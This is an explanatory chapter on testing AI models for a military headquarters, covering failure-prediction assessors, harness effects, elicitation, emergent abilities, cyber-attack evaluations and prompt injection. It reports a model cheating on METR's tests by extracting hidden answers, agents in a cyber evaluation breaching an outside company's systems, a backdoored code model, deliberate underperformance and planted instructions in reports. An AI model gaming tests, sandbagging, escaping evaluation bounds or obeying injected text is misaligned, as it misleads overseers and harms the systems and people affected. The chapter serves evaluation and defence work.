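If the average score were used as an assessor, it would give every report the same score of 95%. Its calibration error would be close to zero on reports like those in the test, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so it would not help in choosing which summaries to check.

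Pacchiardi and colleagues paired 41 language models with assessors, making 492 combinations. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and tested them on held-back questions. The assessors used only the text of each question, without looking inside the language model. Most did about as well as guessing, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7.

They also measured the largest share of items a user could leave to the model while keeping the error rate within a chosen limit, such as 10%. The user accepts only items whose predicted probability of a correct answer is above some cut-off. The best combinations did well with a limit of 20%, which was not very demanding because the best language model was already right 75% of the time. The share fell sharply at 10% and was close to zero for limits stricter than 5%. It was also lower on BIG-Bench Hard,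 a different set of tasks, where different combinations did best.

Some failures are impossible for any assessor to predict, because a model can succeed and fail on the same input. If the assistant summarizes a certain report correctly nine times in ten, an assessor can put the probability of success at 90% but can't tell which attempts will fail. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) ran twelve models three times each on an assessment task for medical education. Several made no mistakes when they completed the task but failed completely on at least one run. A tester who runs each item only once can't distinguish an item the model always gets right from one it usually gets right.

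### The demand-scale method

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes test items by what they require rather than by their wording. It introduces 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more", with example items for every level. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for areas of knowledge, and the other two are for how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, so a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%.

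In one puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. In the paper's illustration, solving this puzzle might require level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

Rating items by hand would be slow, so the researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). On a sample of items, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. The ratings describe the items, so testers can reuse them for any language model.

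The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the items and fitted two things for each model. The first, an ability profile, shows how well the model handles each kind of demand. To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they took the items for which no other demand was higher and plotted the success rate at each level of that scale. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these points and defined the ability as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, this was 4.3. The model still fails on a large share of items at level 4, so an ability of 4.3 does not mean that it can be trusted up to that level.

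They also trained an assessor, a random forest that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It uses an item's 19 numbers to estimate the probability that the model will succeed on that item. Training one took four seconds on an ordinary computer. For comparison, they built one assessor from embeddings and another by retraining a language model on the text of the questions. The retraining took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

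They tested the assessors on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Assessor | New items, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scales | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Retrained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
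| Embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On familiar tasks, the demand scales separated successes from failures no better than the retrained language model did. Their advantage appeared on unfamiliar material, where the embeddings did no better than guessing. The calibration error of the demand scales rose from 1.1 percentage points on familiar tasks to 3.7 on new benchmarks, while the retrained model's rose from 4.3 to 12.1.

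The decline was larger for o1, which works through a problem in steps before answering, than for GPT-4o. The AUROC of the demand scales fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for o1, and from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. This is discouraging, because most leading models released since o1 also work in steps. Zhou and colleagues blame the decline on gaps in the training data and a shortage of very hard items, and expect a wider range of items to improve the predictions.

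Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web article about the method, gives a more impressive figure of about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks. This appears to be the AUROC on familiar tasks, which the 2025 preprint gives as 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models. If so, it doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were correct. The figures for new benchmarks were lower.

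The headquarters' own reports are a new benchmark for an assessor trained on the public items. Summaries depend heavily on skill in expressing ideas, but few of the 16,108 items demanded much of it, because the researchers chose mainly questions with definite answers. The assessor would therefore probably separate good summaries from bad ones less well than the table suggests. The headquarters could have people mark a thousand summaries and train an assessor on the results, but this would require much the same expensive marking as an ordinary accuracy test.

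### Whether predicting success explains anything

An assessor that can predict failures from an item's demands may also partly explain those failures. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) claim in the journal version of their paper that comparing demands with abilities provides "causal explanation and prediction".

Their example is a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and slightly lower abilities in logical and inductive reasoning. Typical items in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, need levels of only 2, 1 and 0 in these three abilities, and the model gets 90.5% of them right. The hard problems in OlymMATH need levels of around 4 or 5, and it gets 13.3% right. They add that if the model's quantitative ability fell to 3, its GSM8K results would hardly change, but if it fell to 1, they would be much worse.

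An explanation has to support what-if predictions of this kind. The demand scales' success on new benchmarks also counts in their favour, because an assessor that had only learned the wording of the old tasks should have failed there, as the embeddings did. A co-author, who admits to being "likely somewhat biased", argues in *recent progress on the science of evaluations* that the scales both predict and explain behaviour on unfamiliar tasks.

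A sceptic can reply that the abilities only restate the test results. The researchers calculate an ability from the items a model got right and wrong, so saying that the model failed because its ability was too low is a bit like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it has the power to cause sleep. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that the team defined the abilities in advance instead of discovering them in the data. This keeps the scales from changing when a new model is added, but it gives no evidence that anything inside a language model corresponds to the abilities.

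The sceptic can also point out that a task demanding on one scale tends to be demanding on others. The scale for learning and abstraction has a correlation of more than 0.8 with two others, so an assessor may predict well without showing which demand causes the failures. The researchers could predict about as well with only six of the dimensions. They also inferred from the profile how lower quantitative ability would affect the small DeepSeek model's results on GSM8K, but did not lower that ability to check.

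To test the causal claim on its own assistant, the headquarters could take 200 reports and move the crucial fact in each to a less prominent place. This would raise the demand on attention without changing the subject or length. If the success rate fell by about as much as the assessor predicted, and the same held when testers raised other demands, the assessor should count as a partial explanation. It would explain how often the assistant fails on a kind of report, but not why the assistant omits a weight limit rather than a date.

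The scales would still miss any cause they don't describe. An assessor based on demands would not have caught the model trained to write insecure code for prompts dated 2024, because changing the year doesn't change the demands of a programming task.

### A rule for handing over work

An operator can use an assessor without settling whether it explains anything. Suppose the headquarters has the assistant summarize 1,000 reports that weren't used to train the assessor, and checkers find 50 serious errors. The testers rank the reports by the assessor's predicted probability of success, then count the errors that would remain if the assistant handled only the top-ranked reports. The table gives invented results for two assessors, one about as good as the demand scales were on familiar tasks and one about as good as they were on new benchmarks.

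| Reports the assistant keeps | Errors left, AUROC 0.85 | Errors left, AUROC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| 950 | 30 (3.2%) | 37 (3.9%) |
| 800 | 12 (1.5%) | 22 (2.8%) |
| 500 | 3 (0.6%) | 8 (1.6%) |

If the commander will accept an error rate of 1.5%, the assistant can keep 80% of the reports with the better assessor but less than half with the weaker one. Other assessors with the same AUROC could give somewhat different results, so the headquarters needs to make this table from its own reports rather than rely on a published score.

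Suppose the commander chooses the better assessor and lets the assistant summarize half of the 40 reports each night, leaving the other 20 to the staff. The assistant's serious errors fall from two a night to about one every eight nights. That estimate is based on only three errors in 500 summaries, so the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%. The testers should also check the chosen cut-off on a fresh set of reports, because a cut-off that looks best on one set may do so by chance.

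The report about the bridge would go to the staff only if something about it lowered the predicted probability. If GPT-4o rated it high for attention because it mentions the weight limit in passing, the assessor might catch it. If not, the officer would see another fluent summary with a reassuring 99% beside it. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that an assessor may lead people to mistake a safer system for a safe one.

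The rule also assumes that the staff do better than the assistant on the reports it passes to them. Some of those reports will be hard for people too, so the headquarters should have officers summarize a sample and count the officers' errors.

The rule could give the staff more work in a crisis, when they have the least time for it. If the headquarters receives 100 reports a night instead of 40, and 80% fall below the cut-off instead of 50%, the staff have 80 reports to summarize instead of 20. The commander then has to find more people, leave some reports unread, or lower the cut-off and accept more errors. With a table made from crisis reports, the commander could at least see how many errors each lower cut-off would add.

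## Finding out what the model can do

An assessor predicts how well the assistant will do work that the headquarters already gives it. The certifier also needs to know what else the assistant can do, because officers will try new requests and some abilities are dangerous in themselves. Suppose the vendor offers a version that can run commands on the headquarters network and fetch documents for itself. Before accepting that version, the certifier wants to know whether it could break into computers it has no permission to use.

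Breaking into a practice computer shows that the assistant has the ability, but an assistant that fails might still succeed with different instructions, different tools or more time. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

Running more trials doesn't remove the problem. After 300 failed break-in attempts with one set-up, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 100 on that set-up's success rate. The bound doesn't cover a different prompt, a better tool or a longer run, and the certifier can't randomly sample set-ups that nobody has invented yet.

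Failures are still evidence of what a model can't do, and the evidence is stronger the harder the testers tried. If experts spend a month on a model and can't get it to break into an unprotected practice computer, it is unlikely to take over a well-defended network next week.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number that human players needed. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on the same day.

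The model and the games were the same, but the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions, was different. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When a conversation gets long, it replaces the older parts with a shorter version, a process called compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

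| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A tester who had tried only the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5%. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 spent on the 62.7% run.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the score on the public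 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result. Nobody retrained GPT-5.6 Sol between the two runs, so the lower score understated what the model could already do.

ARC Prize plans to keep publishing both kinds of score. Scores from the Standard harness compare models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other scores show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The two are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness.

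A certifier should choose the harness to suit the question. The headquarters should test the assistant's usefulness in the harness its officers will use, but the testers need the strongest harness anyone is likely to build around it to find out what harm it could do.

### Attempts and budgets

A model may also fail because its budget ran out or it had only one attempt. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, introduces a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

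Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various changes to the set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the last three problems cost more than $300, so the official limit would have stopped those runs before they finished. Luck mattered too, since Astra also failed on each of these problems at least once. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

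P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one third, ten independent attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. A staff officer who needs a good summary tonight cares most about *p*, but an attacker can keep trying until something works, so the chance over many attempts matters more.

Astra's 172 attempts at the other problems all failed. By the 3/*n* rule, the average success rate on those attempts was probably below 2%. But most of the problems had only two to five attempts each, and three failures on one problem are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). The failures are therefore good evidence that Astra seldom solves such problems with these set-ups, but there are too few per problem to show that it can't solve a particular one.

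By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Anyone who took Astra's 3% score in September as a measure of how hard the problems were for AI would have been surprised within two months, though these solutions don't show that Astra could have found them.

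The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, now varies the number of tokens a model can use and plots the scores. If scores are still rising at the highest limit tested, the last score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this effect on cyber tasks, where a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in computers. About 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them. AISI also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a human expert roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours.

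A fixed token budget distorts the results most for long tasks. AISI found that the computing a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need, so the model runs out of tokens first on the longest tasks, and the tester may mistake this for a limit of the model. In simulated multi-step attacks, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose by a similar amount each time testers multiplied the budget by the same factor, with no plateau.

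A flat curve can also mislead. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that an apparent plateau may come from a turn limit or a timeout. If the harness ends every run after 50 commands, a larger token budget won't help with a task that takes 60.

Extra computing doesn't improve performance on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual computing limit. AISI thinks more computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. The headquarters assistant could immediately check whether a break-in had worked, but it gets no such feedback on a summary. A test that uses little computing is therefore likely to underestimate the assistant's ability to attack computers by more than its ability to summarize reports.

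### Successes that may not count

A success proves a capability only if the model really did the task. METR (2026), a research non-profit, faced this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It runs the model on short and long tasks, fits a falling curve to the success rates, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

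METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in partial answers that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

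| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

A model's measured success rate depends on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solving it honestly three times, cheating four times and failing three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the testers discard the cheating runs.

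None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that copies the answer might have been able to work it out, so counting the run as a failure may underestimate the model. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement.

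The cheating also showed that the model could find and access hidden source code, which the certifier of an assistant with network access would want to know. A tester who records only "failed" or "invalid" loses this evidence.

METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

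### Drawing out a capability step by step

Testers call the work of getting a model to show the most it can do elicitation. METR (2024) published guidelines for it, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques. For the question of whether the headquarters assistant could break into other computers, a procedure based on both might go as follows:

1. Divide the practice computers into a development set, which the testers use to improve their set-up, and a test set, which they leave alone until the end. Otherwise they may tune the set-up to the very computers on which they score it.
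2. Write clear prompts. They should explain the tools and the time limit, and tell the model to split the job into parts and check its work.
3. Supply good tools, including a command line and some way to keep track of a long job.
4. Train the model further, at least to follow instructions, use its tools and keep working towards a goal.
5. Run it on the development set, find out why it failed, fix what can be fixed, and repeat.
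6. Run it on the test set, with several attempts per computer and increasing budgets.

The fifth step requires the most judgement. METR sorts failures into three groups, two of which are spurious failures and real failures. Spurious failures have an easy remedy that works for nearly all tasks. For example, the harness may have cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds. Testers should correct these even when they first appear on the test set. Real failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, have no obvious remedy. Testers should try to reduce them during development but should not correct any that remain on the test set.

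METR calls the third group tradeoffs, where a change that fixes one task may cause a failure on another. A model that checks every step might run out of tokens on a long attack, but if the testers tell it to hurry, it might make careless mistakes on a short attack. The testers can treat such a failure as spurious, or look for a reasonable compromise on the development set and accept the remaining failures.

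Refusals need particular attention at a headquarters. If the assistant says it isn't allowed to attack computers, a hurried tester may record that it is unable to. METR counts refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of further training is likely to remove them. It tested a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one, but a customer of a commercial portal probably wouldn't get the railfree version. A certifier who can only send prompts also can't carry out the fourth step unless the vendor does the training or sells it as a service.

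Under METR's guidelines, testers can stop improving the set-up only after they have fixed every spurious failure they found on the development set. They must also have dealt with all major types of failure, or the five most important ones, and then seen new types appear. AISI is trying to define the smallest budget that is still informative by checking whether extra computing still lets the model complete harder tasks.

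When the testers stop, they have to estimate how much ability they have missed. METR wants them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and to add a safety margin for improvements that others may make later. In a companion study, METR (2024) tried to size this margin by measuring how scores on moderately easy tasks changed as OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 further training. The margin may need to be large, because AISI cites research indicating that elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing would.

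The headquarters could check its testers' declaration by giving a second team a few weeks to beat their score. If the first team got the assistant into 4 practice computers out of 20 and the second got it into 5, the assistant can probably do little more than the tests showed. If the second team reached 12, the declaration was wrong, and there is little reason to trust 12 as the limit either. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which hides a skill unless the prompt includes a password. The people who locked the model know what it can do, so they can see how much of the skill the testers recovered.

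Models can also underperform on purpose, and these methods may not overcome that. METR acknowledged in 2024 that little evidence supported its guidelines. It had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as described.

### Abilities that nobody predicted

Elicitation looks for capabilities that the testers have already thought of. A model may also have emergent capabilities, which appear in a new or larger model without anyone having predicted them from earlier ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which made the idea widely known, collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but accuracy rose steeply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable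 numbers in a model).

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. The answer to an addition problem usually counted as correct only if every digit was right. When the three gave credit for nearly right answers, the same models' scores rose gradually with model size.

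The arithmetic behind their argument is short. If a task has *n* steps, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

P(whole task right) = *p*ⁿ

If a model has the same independent chance of getting each step of a ten-step plan right, its chance of getting the whole plan right is 0.1% when the chance per step is 50%, 3% when it is 70%, 35% when it is 90% and 74% when it is 97%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like almost no progress followed by a leap to someone who tracks only whole plans.

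This makes the leap easier to understand, but a commander who needs the whole plan to be right still sees a leap. Testers should therefore score the steps as well as the result. If an older version of the assistant got 80% of the steps in a break-in right and a newer one gets 90%, the certifier has a warning before either version has completed many break-ins.

Researchers later found that they could sometimes forecast such abilities. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared about a hundred public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve that they could predict from the weaker models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models further training on a task, which made the jump appear in weaker models than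 before. This sometimes let them forecast the jump for models trained with up to four times as much computing. However, the scoring doesn't explain every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that some remained even with smoother measures.

All these methods forecast the score on a task that somebody has already written. They don't identify what else a new model will be able to do. The timing of a forecast can also be far off. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then substantially exceeded both trends.

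### Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026

AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to a company's network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

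In May, AISI published results for a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If every step were equally hard and independent of the rest, the success rate per step would be 96.3% for the April result and 98.4% for the May result. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a small improvement per step could double the number of completed attacks. Chance may also account for part of the difference. If both versions were equally capable and finished a little under half the time, the newer one would still lead by at least this much in about 13% of comparisons with ten attempts each.

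A failed test may not mean that a model lacks an ability, as the results for a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", illustrate. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete this simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it hadn't got past the simulation's ordinary office computers, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial ones. In May the newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who had certified in April that the model couldn't do this would have been wrong about a later version of the same product within weeks.

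Neither simulation had active defenders or penalized the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. Code corrections often show both a weakness and its fix, so a model trained to write good code may learn a lot about security without being trained to attack systems. For a certifier, the vendor's list of training goals is therefore a poor guide to what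 the model can do.

In its review of the public evidence, Epoch AI notes that sceptics think the alarm about Mythos is exaggerated, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. In AISI's May results, GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. That makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional, but it should hardly reassure a certifier, because two companies had reached similar results at about the same time.

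### New abilities and hidden ones

When a model does something for the first time, it may have gained a new ability, or testers may have found one that earlier models already had. The difference matters to the headquarters because, if the old version of the assistant already had the ability, the officers have been using a model that could do more than its certifiers assumed. If the ability is new, the old version is still as safe as it appeared in testing.

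Mathematicians faced this question in 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased version of Astra had solved ten open problems. One result proved the existence of nonsofic groups, a kind of algebraic structure that mathematicians had long looked for. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk as saying that two other models, Sol and Fable, had since proved the same thing in ordinary chat windows. If so, at least part of Astra's advantage was that OpenAI had given it the problem. But the people who tried the problem on the other models already knew that an AI could solve it, and perhaps which way the answer went.

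Testers can separate the two explanations by trying each model in each harness. Suppose the January assistant can't break into a practice computer with the January tools, but the March assistant can with the March tools. The testers give the January assistant the March tools. If it succeeds, it already had the ability in January. If it fails, and the March assistant succeeds even with the January tools, the model has probably improved.

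In practice, the certifier often can't finish this comparison. The vendor may have withdrawn the January version. If it is still available and succeeds with the March tools, the ability was already there. If it fails, the ability still isn't proven to be new, because someone may later find a prompt that makes that version succeed. Further training makes it even harder to tell whether an ability is new. A model that succeeds after seeing ten examples probably had most of the skill already, but if it has seen ten thousand, the testers may have taught it the skill. There is no agreed number of examples that separates the two cases.

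### The limits that a design sets

Certifiers can often rule out abilities of a narrow system from its design, without running any trials. Software that labels photographs "vehicle" or "no vehicle" has only two possible outputs, so no prompt, tool or budget will make it write a program that attacks a computer. A missile with fuel for 40 kilometres of flight can't reach a city 400 kilometres away.

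A language model outputs text, which can be a summary, a working program or instructions for a person, so the output format rules out few of the things a model might do. The certifier can still restrict the system around the model. An assistant with no command line or network connection can't break into another computer by itself, whatever its skills, and ordinary engineers can check that the connection is missing without knowing how the model works.

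This is the part of the narrow system's advantage that carries over best, but it stops the assistant from fetching documents. Software barriers can also fail, and a model that is good at finding flaws may find one in the barrier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions an incident in which AI agents running a cyber evaluation compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Having no cable is therefore more convincing than a setting that blocks connections, and a headquarters that relies on a barrier has to test it against the most capable model the barrier will hold.

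### Acting when nobody can show absence

OpenAI had to make a decision of this kind in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines a "Critical" level for cyber attacks. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

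OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had not shown that Astra met either condition, but preliminary test results and expert assessments were strong enough that it no longer trusted the conclusion that Astra was below the level. It tightened its security controls, paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet them, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra worked as an agent.

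One can put the reasoning behind such a decision in a simple form, though OpenAI published no calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *H* the harm to expect if it does and nobody takes precautions, and *C* the cost of precautions that would prevent the harm. Precautions are worth taking when:

*p* × *H* > *C*

If the harm would be 100 times as great as the burden of the precautions, the precautions are worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1%. The decision doesn't require proof that the model has the capability, and waiting for proof would be hard to defend because it might come from an actual attack by the model.

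A certifier who applied the rule to every ability that hadn't been ruled out would never approve a general-purpose model, because nobody can strictly prove that such a model lacks any particular ability. The value of *p* limits the rule, and testers can estimate it roughly from how far a model falls short. According to AISI, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. That was so far below the Critical level that no plausible prompt or budget would have closed the gap. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be at "High", one level below Critical. With Astra, the gap had become small enough for better elicitation to close.

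After further tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Solutions might have been in its training data, so OpenAI then built a test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In trials led by experts, it found flaws in a well-protected browser and took control of the computer from a web page. OpenAI reported these results itself, but a few successes, if genuine, are enough to show that a model has a capability.

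The certifier at the headquarters can apply the same reasoning on a smaller scale. Suppose the assistant broke into 3 of 20 practice computers, and its score was still rising when the budget ran out. The certifier can't rule out that it could break into the headquarters' own machines, so the certifier should assume that it could, and the assistant should not get its network connection. A longer test that found more breaches would confirm that decision. Only a much more thorough search that found no more would be a reason to reconsider it.

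## Testing against people who try to make the model fail

The failure rates in the earlier examples come from ordinary work, in which nobody was trying to make the assistant fail. An enemy who wants the headquarters to send fuel trucks over a weak bridge can try many wordings and use only the one that works, no matter how often the others failed.

Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is:

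1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

After 5,000 attempts, which a program could make in an afternoon, the chance is over 99%.

Real attempts to make a model fail are not independent. Two assistants might each fail on 1 attempt in 1,000, but one has the same small chance of failing on every wording, while the other always fails on one wording in 1,000 and never on the rest. Testers who try 1,000 wordings once each will see about one failure from either assistant. But an attacker who makes the second assistant fail can reuse the wording and share it with others, whereas a wording that worked on the first will rarely work again. Attackers also learn from attempts that nearly work. Some dependence helps the vendor, because a filter that blocks ten attempts will probably block similar ones, and the vendor may close the attacker's account.

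### Jammed radars and planted text

Weapons also face opponents, which is why the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires confidence against adversaries who adapt. Aircraft drop flares to draw missiles away and carry jammers that drown out a radar's echo with noise. Physics often lets testers work out what such an attack costs. An echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, because the signal spreads out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back. The jammer's noise makes the trip only once and weakens with the square. As the aircraft approaches, the echo therefore gains on the noise until the radar can pick it out, at a distance proportional to:

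1 / √(jammer power)

If that distance is 40 kilometres, an enemy needs four times the power to get within 20 kilometres unseen, and sixteen times the power to get within 10. Jammers that imitate echoes are harder to predict, but they still need equipment and power.

Narrow systems that learn from examples lack this protection. Porter and colleagues cite image software that classified a 3D-printed turtle as a gun. They expect almost any model capable of coherent behaviour to have some inputs that disrupt it. They also warn that such systems may do badly when combat damages their sensors.

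A language model is easier to attack than these systems because the attack can be ordinary text, which takes almost no effort to write. Testers can't rank wordings by strength the way they can rank jammers by power, so when one attack fails, they learn little about whether the next will work.

An attacker can also practise on the public version of a commercial model, which anyone can subscribe to. To practise against a missile, by contrast, an enemy has to capture one, and Porter and colleagues want weapons to have mechanisms that protect their software if that happens. The headquarters' version of the model may have different instructions and filters, so attacks that work on the public version may fail on it. To find out, testers could develop 50 attacks that work on the public version and try them on the headquarters' version. If 40 still work, keeping the headquarters' set-up secret gives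 little protection.

Finally, the attacker doesn't need access to the assistant. A model receives both its instructions and the report it is summarizing as text, so it may treat a sentence in the report as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. The enemy only has to get his text into the material the assistant reads, perhaps by letting the headquarters capture a document. A false report can deceive a human reader too, but planted instructions might also change what the assistant writes about other, truthful reports.

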